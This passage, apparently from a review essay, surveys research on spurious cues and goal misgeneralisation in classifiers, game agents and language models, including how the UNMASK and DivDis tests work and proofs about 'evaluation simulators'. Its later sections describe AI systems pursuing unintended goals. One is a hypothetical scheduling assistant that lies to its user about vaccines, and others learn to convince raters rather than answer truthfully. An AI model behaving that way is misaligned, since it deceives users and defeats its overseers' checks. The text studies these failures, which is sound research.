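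When networks trained from different seeds vary widely in their behaviour, training has left some of that behaviour to chance. This does not necessarily mean that any of them relies on the wrong cause, since classifiers can differ in their sensitivity to blur without relying on a misleading feature. Networks can also behave alike because they all make the same mistake. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, consistently relied on the simple feature.

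### Testing a known suspect

If engineers suspect that a network relies on a particular feature, they can build cases in which that feature and the cause call for different responses. The coloured digits and the mismatched birds and backgrounds are tests of this kind. Another uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In the usual training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. Anyone who knows this training history can guess that the agent should be tested on levels with the coin somewhere else.

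A success rate can partly hide reliance on the wrong cause, so it needs to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 of the usual levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, which the researchers used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference suggests that the trained agent was not usually looking for the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

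A test with conflicting cues can also identify the wrong feature. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Agents that went to the red line appeared to prefer shape, but they could have been detecting their target through the red channel, whatever its shape, because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. When the researchers offered a green line and a red line, the agents' choices correlated with their earlier ones. The apparent preference for shape came from the colour channel each agent had happened to learn.

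Engineers can also edit the suspect feature alone and check whether the output changes. The causality score for game-playing models works similarly, but it swaps whole frames, so it can't separate the effects of different objects on the screen. Editing can miss a model's reliance on a feature or wrongly suggest it. If the dashboard also displayed the word "BRAKE", covering the lamp would change nothing, because the model could use the word instead. If engineers covered the lamp with a grey patch, the model might respond to the patch itself, which it had never seen in training.

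### Searching for suspects

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for suspect features in text. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence in a contradiction often contains a word such as "never" or "no", so a classifier can do fairly well by looking for those words.

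A language model read examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns for MNLI, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The researchers kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the ten with the highest scores.

These associations are facts about the data. To find out whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK first screens it on texts where the correct label is not the one the pattern suggests. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 60 of 200 such texts that contain a negation word, and for 40 of 400 that don't. The rates are 30% and 10%. If negation made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 100/600, or 1/6, and the usual test statistic is

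z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √( 1/6 × 5/6 × (1/200 + 1/400) ) ≈ 0.20 / 0.032 ≈ 6.2.

Chance alone would produce a z this large less than once in a billion tests. But the texts with negation may differ in other ways, such as being harder to understand, and those differences may cause the classifier's errors.

In the next step, a second language model therefore edits the text to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. "The shop never opens on Sundays" might become "The shop stays closed on Sundays". A program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The researchers count the classifier as relying on the pattern if the edits lower the probability it gives to the label the pattern suggests, and the drop is both large enough and statistically significant.

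All ten patterns passed the screening on two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so screening alone might have produced several false alarms. Four of the patterns show the range of results:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio in the data | Average drop after editing (percentage points) | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
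| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but the model may use this one even though the test didn't show a significant effect. The average drop was almost as large as the one for negation words, and the pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few edits to detect one.

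In tests on classifiers that detect toxic comments, the method found that words for religions, races and sexual orientations made BERT much more likely to call a comment toxic, with drops of 43 to 52 points after editing. It missed male and female terms, although the data set treats both as identity categories. It also can't find cues such as topic or style, because no simple program recognises them.

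The largest drop in this task, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". UNMASK lists these as a spurious cue, but this looks like a false alarm because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, and removing it may make the comment harmless. On film reviews, the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns the researchers could test. They explain that reviews express sentiment through words of praise or complaint, and the same reasoning seems to apply to insults in toxic comments. UNMASK can show that a model relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the model should rely on it.

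The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the drop may overstate the effect of any one of them. Removing one pattern at a time may instead understate its effect. For example, interjections failed the test for BERT when the researchers removed them alone, although they seemed to contribute when other cues were present.

### Making models disagree

If nobody knows which wrong cause a model might be relying on, engineers can train several models that fit the same data in different ways and see where they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training pictures that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both label these pictures perfectly, but they would disagree about a cow on sand. Having a person label that one picture would show which classifier was right.

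Simply training twice is unlikely to produce both classifiers, because training tends to favour the same easy feature each time. The researchers' method, DivDis, trains a single network with two or more output layers, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled pictures. They also receive unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and training pushes their predictions there towards being statistically independent. It does this by reducing their mutual information,

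I = Σ p(a, b) log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where a and b are the predictions of two heads. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads use the background, they always agree and I is log 2, or about 0.69. If one uses the animal and the other the background, all four pairs of predictions are equally common and I is 0. Training the heads merely to disagree would leave a loophole, since one head could reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled pictures while using the same feature. Mutual information closes it, because I is again 0.69 in that case.

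A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the engineers keep the head that does best. The researchers tried this on a version of the Waterbirds data in which every training picture had a matching background. With 16 labels, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, while two separately trained networks scored 36.0%, even with the same selection step. On pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, a map of the important regions showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A person could therefore have chosen between them by looking at a single training picture.

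DivDis would miss the problem if the unlabelled pictures contained no cows on sand and no camels on grass, since the two classifiers would then agree on every picture. It can also raise a false alarm, because disagreement shows only that the data allow more than one rule, and the model already in use may follow the right one.

### When models agree on a mistake

Disagreement between models is easier to collect when it arises without special training. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that runs many language models on the same software tasks. The system first exposed a silent error in a code translation when a second model, tried only to save money, gave a different result. Different outputs can both be valid, so a disagreement is a reason to check for an error, not proof of one. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and tendencies.

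Models can agree and still be wrong. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), an ordinary set of networks agreed almost unanimously about points beyond their training range but were badly wrong, because they all extended their predictions in the same direction. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models made ten attempts at each of a benchmark's vague programming tasks. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of those tasks, depending on the model and version, all ten programs from the same model behaved identically, so a user comparing them would have seen no sign that the request had more than one reading.

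Larger language models may give even less warning. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds became less alike partway through training, and that only the larger ones then slowly became more alike again. The models agreed less reliably on rare words and content words. So the seed may matter less for large models on ordinary text, but these models could also be converging on the same shortcut.

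Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found both kinds of error in a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted what the robot would see next, and high disagreement among them was meant to signal that the world had changed. When the floor became slippery, the networks' error in predicting the block's position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, more than any physical change did.

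The networks did not disagree about the slippery floor because it shows up only in how the block moves, and none of them used the block's motion. When the researchers replaced the recent frames with copies of the current one, which removed every sign of movement, the predictions were hardly any worse. Friction never varied in training, so the networks had no reason to learn to use motion, and more varied random seeds would be unlikely to help. The gap between each prediction and what happened next did reveal the slippery floor, because it doubled, but a robot can measure that gap only after it has acted. The test covered one task and three lightly trained networks, though a fully trained published model also ignored motion.

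### Looking inside the network

Interpretability methods examine a network's internal activity, whereas the inductive bias probe uses how a network learns new tasks to infer what it distinguishes. *Understanding RL Vision* applies one interpretability method, feature attribution, to an agent trained on CoinRun. The researchers grouped the activity of a hidden layer into features that responded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. At one moment this estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

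To check the method, the researchers edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other abilities hardly changed, so the feature was labelled correctly. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore removed only about two fifths of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, and the agent must have had other ways of detecting them that the analysis missed.

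Feature labels can also cause false alarms. People name a feature after what they see in the pictures that activate it most. One feature's strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them.

The method worked worst on the agents that most needed checking. Agents trained on 100 levels finished nearly all of those levels but fewer than two thirds of new ones. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of these agents' features to be interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at.

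*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies attribution maps to an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. The wall at the end seemed to matter more than the coin, but the maps could not rule out that the coin mattered too. It was often unclear whether an object counted for or against success, and even buzzsaws sometimes appeared to count for it. Moving the coin shows more clearly what the agent does.

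Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for reliance on the wrong cause in language models. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, here the activity of one layer of the language model. A sparse autoencoder has more internal units than that layer but lets only a few be active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to one concept. A unit that responded to both gender and profession, for example, might reveal a biased association.

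Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and conclude that such explanations often fail when the data change. The concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training text. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Altering a feature can also affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input but fail on a similar one. These faults are serious in a method for finding spurious correlations, because such correlations cause errors when the data change.

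Their example of a translation model shows how a false alarm can arise. Spanish, unlike English, marks a doctor as male or female, so a model translating "the doctor" must use one form or the other. Suppose that in the data the researchers examine, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model use the masculine form. If the researchers conclude that the neuron detects doctors when it actually detects men, they will wrongly report that the model is biased. If they make the opposite mistake, they will miss a real bias. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs would show which one it detects, but only if the researchers had thought of both possibilities.

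## When does a mistaken cause become a mistaken goal?

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun still clears gaps, dodges enemies and finds its way through levels it has never seen. The driving model that hit a stopped car had failed at driving, but this agent succeeds at something other than what its designers wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct feedback. Capability misgeneralisation is incompetence in new situations.

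An agent can learn a mistaken cause or a mistaken goal even when the reward is exactly right. A badly written reward is a separate problem, and engineers can usually tell which problem they have from the agent's score. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly while doing something its designers didn't want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a faulty reward, in which people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct but no better at answering correctly.

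Sometimes we can't tell whether a model learned the wrong goal, because nobody knows what feedback its behaviour would have received in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022; a different Shah led the simplicity-bias experiments) discusses InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop, it gave detailed advice. If the people rating its answers in training had mostly seen innocent questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded this answer too, in which case the feedback was at fault.

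Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal R, and the other treats it as running a fixed routine d:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × prior(R),

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × prior(d).

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but the agent explanation fits better on average. The researchers calculated both sums for a small grid in which each possible goal was one square. A policy that always walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting square moved. Larger environments have far too many goals and routines for this calculation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low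 the reward must be.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, meaning a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer recognise the coin might count as having the wrong goal.

### The standard experiments

Langosco and colleagues tested how consistent the failure in CoinRun was by training a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of them greatly reduced the share of test levels in which the agent skipped it and ran to the end, and moving it more often helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect it anywhere in the level.

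It is surprising that 2% was enough, because networks in the simplicity-bias experiments kept relying on a simple feature even though 5% of their training examples contradicted it. One possible reason for the difference is that those networks could memorise the exceptions, whereas CoinRun can generate too many levels to memorise.

A small amount of variety worked less well in a maze game where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

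In the same experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The two objects differed in colour and shape, and position favoured neither.

In the last of these games, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

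This mistake differs from the others because keys really do help to open chests. The agent had learned to collect keys for their own sake, rather than confusing a correlate with a cause, and it kept collecting them when they were no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, so it is easier to learn from.

In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every time. It gains points for a correct visit and loses points for a wrong one. The agent was not designed to fail, but in training a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed the new partner too and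 scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was capability misgeneralisation, and it lowered the score much less.

### False belief or wrong goal?

In the usual CoinRun levels, the coin earns the reward and the wall merely stands next to it, much as the dashboard lamp accompanies braking. An agent that goes to the wall may wrongly treat reaching the wall as what earns the reward. That would be causal confusion. But it may instead represent the coin's role correctly and still head for the wall. Its behaviour in an ordinary test level would be the same either way, so telling the two apart takes other observations:

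| | Where the agent predicts more reward | What it does after seeing that the wall pays nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief about the reward | At the wall, even without the coin | Goes for the coin |
| Wrong goal | At the coin | Keeps going to the wall |

The CoinRun agent does contain a reward prediction, because it combines an actor that chooses the moves with a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. It is reasonable for the coin to make no difference at the start of a level, since in training it was usually still out of sight. At the end, however, there is no reward to earn without the coin, so the critic was wrong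 about what causes the reward.

The actor did not follow the critic, however. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's reward estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor guided by it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The critic only helps train the actor and doesn't choose moves during a test. Neither "false belief" nor "wrong goal" describes this agent very well, because the critic had learned that the wall means reward, while the actor had learned to go right.

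The table's second column can't be tested on the CoinRun agent, because that agent neither receives its score as an input nor learns during a test. The agent that followed its partner did receive its past rewards, and it kept following while it lost points, which looks more like a wrong goal. But its partner in training had never been wrong, so it may never have learned to treat a loss as evidence against the partner. If so, no evidence could change its mistaken belief, and it would behave as if it had the wrong goal.

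Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, provides a cleaner case. Shah and colleagues gave it ten examples of a task that required asking the user for the values of two unknown letters and then working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6" it answered 8. The model could do the arithmetic, and its instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. It seems to have learned to ask at least one question before answering.

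The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal matters because better prediction should correct only the belief. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that plans using two learned models:

- a transition model, P(next state | current state, action), which predicts what each action will do;
- a reward model, P(reward | state), which scores the predicted results.

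Improving the transition model usually makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent also becomes better at reaching the wrong result. Suppose a coin lies below a narrow ledge and the reward model gives a high score only for reaching the wall. An agent that judges its jumps badly falls off the ledge three times in ten and lands on the coin. With a better transition model, it reaches the wall every time and never collects the coin.

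In this design, the goal is a prediction about reward, so it is also a kind of belief. The same is true of a flight-booking assistant described by Shah and colleagues, which has to infer what a customer, Alice, wants from two of her past choices. Alice's real preferences give a flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant infers +1, −5 and +2 instead. Both sets of weights fit her past choices, because each time she took the only flight without a stop. If she later has two non-stop flights to choose from, one by day for 5 units and one by night for 9, Alice would score them −5 and −12. The assistant scores them 5 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. Its mistaken goal is also a false belief about what Alice wants.

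The online comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* points out that some theories of behaviour don't separate rewards from beliefs. In practice, the useful question is whether the agent would change course given evidence of what people actually want. The assistant would if it kept learning from Alice's choices, and so would the planner if it kept updating its reward model.

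### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system on one task and then another, so its goals may not come from the latest reward alone. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which produced another 96. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach.

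Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. The researchers gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess ratings:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

For example, a lead of 100 points means the agent should choose A 64% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is the average across a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which also had a distracting object in their training mazes.

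A network that heads for whatever looks most like its target would produce a consistent ranking, so such a ranking doesn't prove that the network has a goal in any strong sense. If an agent trained on red crosses chooses a blue cross, it may value crosses, or it may have mistaken the blue cross for a red one.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence of all. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. The agent in the yellow-line maze had favoured colour, so whether shape or colour matters more depends on the particular shapes and colours.

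The agent kept its preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature the network already uses slows the learning of others.

They also developed a method, latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a very simple simulated agent:

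1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for red and a one for cross.
2. Describe the agent by ten numbers, w. The value it gives an object is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S is the same for every agent and sets how quickly agents learn to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
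3. Turn the values into choices. The chance of reaching object a before object b is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate the training. With only the goal in the maze, the chance of reaching it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). Adjust w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The term τh(p) stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. For a second stage, continue from the same w with the new goal.
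5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error, and repeat.

This gives 57 adjustable numbers, which all the agents share. The simulated training stops when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so each goal ends its stage with a value of 1.43, and the agent reaches that goal about 81% of the time. Each stage moves w only in the direction that raises the current goal's value. Early preferences persist because whatever the agent learned earlier survives unless it lies along that direction.

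The fitted numbers show how much the order can matter. Take one agent that learns to reach a red cross and then a red plus sign, and another that learns them the other way round. If each stage runs until the values settle, the method predicts:

| Order of training | Value of cross shape | Value of plus shape | Chooses a cross over a plus of the same colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross, then red plus | 1.33 | 0.57 | 68% |
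| Red plus, then red cross | 0.54 | 1.07 | 37% |

Both agents prefer the shape they learned first. The first stage has already made red more valuable, so the second goal's value needs a smaller change to reach 1.43, and its shape gains less.

Across all the agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of pairs, depending on how the researchers treated runs that reached neither object. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome was equally likely. A version that considered only the latest goal had a clearly larger error, 0.204. But a version that ignored the order of the goals had an error of only 0.153, so order effects like the one in the table explain only a small part of the agents' preferences. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much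 better than chance.

The study used one network design and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not be true of more complicated goals.

### Keys that open nothing

Language models bring associations from their training text to any task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these associations can distract a model from its goal. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts.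 Fewer than 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, whereas a model with no preference would do so about half the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%), but the difference is too small to mean much.

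Arghal and colleagues suspect that the instruction to reach the goal conflicts with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Nearly all the human players in Dubey and colleagues' platform game also went straight for keys. The same association helps when a key is needed. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models opened 15 doors with keys but solved none of the 105 levels in which a switch opened a distant gate. In 38 of those levels, the agent stood on a working switch, one action away from opening the gate. This looks like a capability failure, since the models had to discover the switch's effect by experiment and nothing suggests they were pursuing another goal.

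Some of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves probably come from a poor representation of the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a readout to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. However, the readout identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, so some errors in the reconstructed grid may come from the readout rather than the model.

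Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate false beliefs from wrong preferences, and both from a failure to act on what the model has represented. They estimated the model's beliefs with readouts and its preferences from its choices. They then calculated how much value each action lost, by the model's own estimated preferences, and split the loss in two:

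total loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the true state.

The belief–action gap is how much the model loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. The rest of the loss is what the model would gain if it knew exactly where it was and what it was carrying. After the model reasoned in writing, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the other part rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So its actions fitted its beliefs better, although the beliefs had become harder to read.

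The estimated preferences are rough. They predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. Neither a false belief about the wall nor a desire to hit it seems a likely explanation. The grid in this study had a locked door, so the results don't explain why the model takes useless keys. A useful start would be to ask the model whether a key would help and compare its answer with its next few moves.

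### Will progress fix it?

The researchers who argued that scaling leaves models causally confused thought this could affect goals as well as abilities. A model that is confused about the causes of what it is supposed to achieve may competently bring about changes that don't earn the reward. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* argues instead that causal confusion is much more a capability problem than a safety problem ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival). It says that everyone misgeneralises when the world changes, as people did when they put lead in petrol. A superintelligent system would also make mistakes, perhaps very subtle ones, and one could concern something vital, such as human consciousness, which it could not experience for itself. But the critic considers this a minor danger compared with the other reasons such a system might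 harm people.

The proponents agreed that a superintelligent system would almost by definition not be causally confused, but said their argument was about whether scaling up training on fixed data would produce such a system at all. They still saw two reasons not to leave the problem to ordinary progress. Developers might find powerful abilities that don't depend on sound causal understanding, and pursue those instead. And if a solution changed the models substantially, safety methods developed on today's models might not work on the new ones.

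Their concession covers false beliefs but not wrong goals. Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents allows for a system that has an accurate causal model and uses it to pursue the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues argue that this is more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life when she always met her friends in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows what she prefers, but it still pushes for a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Better knowledge of medicine or of her wishes would make it more persuasive without correcting its goal.

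The evidence that this happens in practice is much weaker than the argument that it could. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. The failures in games were also easy to see, and in CoinRun, altering a few training levels largely removed the problem. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix failures that their customers notice.

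Each side seems right about a different error. As models become more capable, they will tend to lose false beliefs that make their predictions worse. They have no similar pressure to lose a mistaken goal that earns full reward in every situation the training covers, and greater capability may only make it harder to notice how that goal differs from the intended one before the difference matters.

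## Can training be made to specify the intended cause?

If two goals earn the same reward in every training case, an agent can't learn from the feedback which one its designers meant, even if the feedback is always correct. For example, a million more of the usual CoinRun levels would not have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. To specify the goal, designers have to add information that those cases lack.

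Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this precise. Let U be the reward that developers use in training, Ũ some other reward, and S the set of conditions that training covers. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S,

best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ.

They call this goal-environment ambiguity. The two rewards don't have to be equal, as long as the same behaviour is best for both.

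Suppose an agent behaves optimally for Ũ under all conditions, including those outside training. Its behaviour is also optimal for U under every condition in S, so the feedback gives no reason to change it. If the optimal behaviour for Ũ does very badly by U under some new condition, the agent will misgeneralise its goal there. A training method that could produce any agent that is optimal for U on S could therefore produce this one.

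### Honest answers and accepted answers

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in systems that answer questions. In their example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about the temperature. They would also like to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it, perhaps better than the developers can. But the developers can't reward correct answers about sunshine, because they don't know which answers are correct.

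Even questions about the wind can be ambiguous. While the station's wind gauge works, repeating its reading and reporting the real wind give the same answers. If the gauge jams at zero and the system detects this, repeating the reading still gives an answer of no wind, but reporting the real wind requires inferring it from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record is honest but not truthful when the linesman makes a mistake. The researchers prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

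The reward comes from an evaluator, who can be wrong. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 simple programs as working or faulty, and an agent learns from these labels. It then meets 100 programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent that can spot the faults and an agent that predicts what the engineer would say both score 1,000 out of 1,000 in training, but they disagree about all 100 new programs. If the engineer kept scoring the answers, the honest agent would score 0 out of 100 on these.

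Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would give. They prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs perfectly in training is an evaluation simulator, because the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Random mistakes do less harm, because an evaluator who wrongly marks one answer in ten still rewards the true answer nine times out of ten.

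The theorem about error-free training makes these assumptions:

- Feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, and they can't read the agent's beliefs.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- Training can produce any agent that behaves as well as possible under every training condition. For all the developers know, the method is indifferent between such agents.
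- The evaluator is always right under the training conditions but wrong under some other condition.

The theorem depends mostly on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define by what the developers know. It is therefore close to the claim that developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator can't be certain of avoiding one. But it also shows that perfect feedback during training isn't enough to rule one out.

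Real training favours some solutions over others because every network has an inductive bias. This bias could favour honesty, because an honest agent needs only a model of the world, while an evaluation simulator also needs a model of the evaluator. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people would say, so it may easily learn to simulate an evaluator. The theorem doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

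It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. Developers can also sometimes let the evaluator see more by making a hidden variable visible. For example, astronomers had only inferred Neptune's position until Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues don't propose a solution, and they doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

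### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers who can't write down a reward often learn one from people's choices. A person looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to score attempts so that its scores predict the choices. In the standard version, the probability that the person prefers attempt 1 is

P(1 over 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

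where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two attempts. This adds a second place where causal confusion can arise, because the reward model may itself rely on a correlate of what people wanted.

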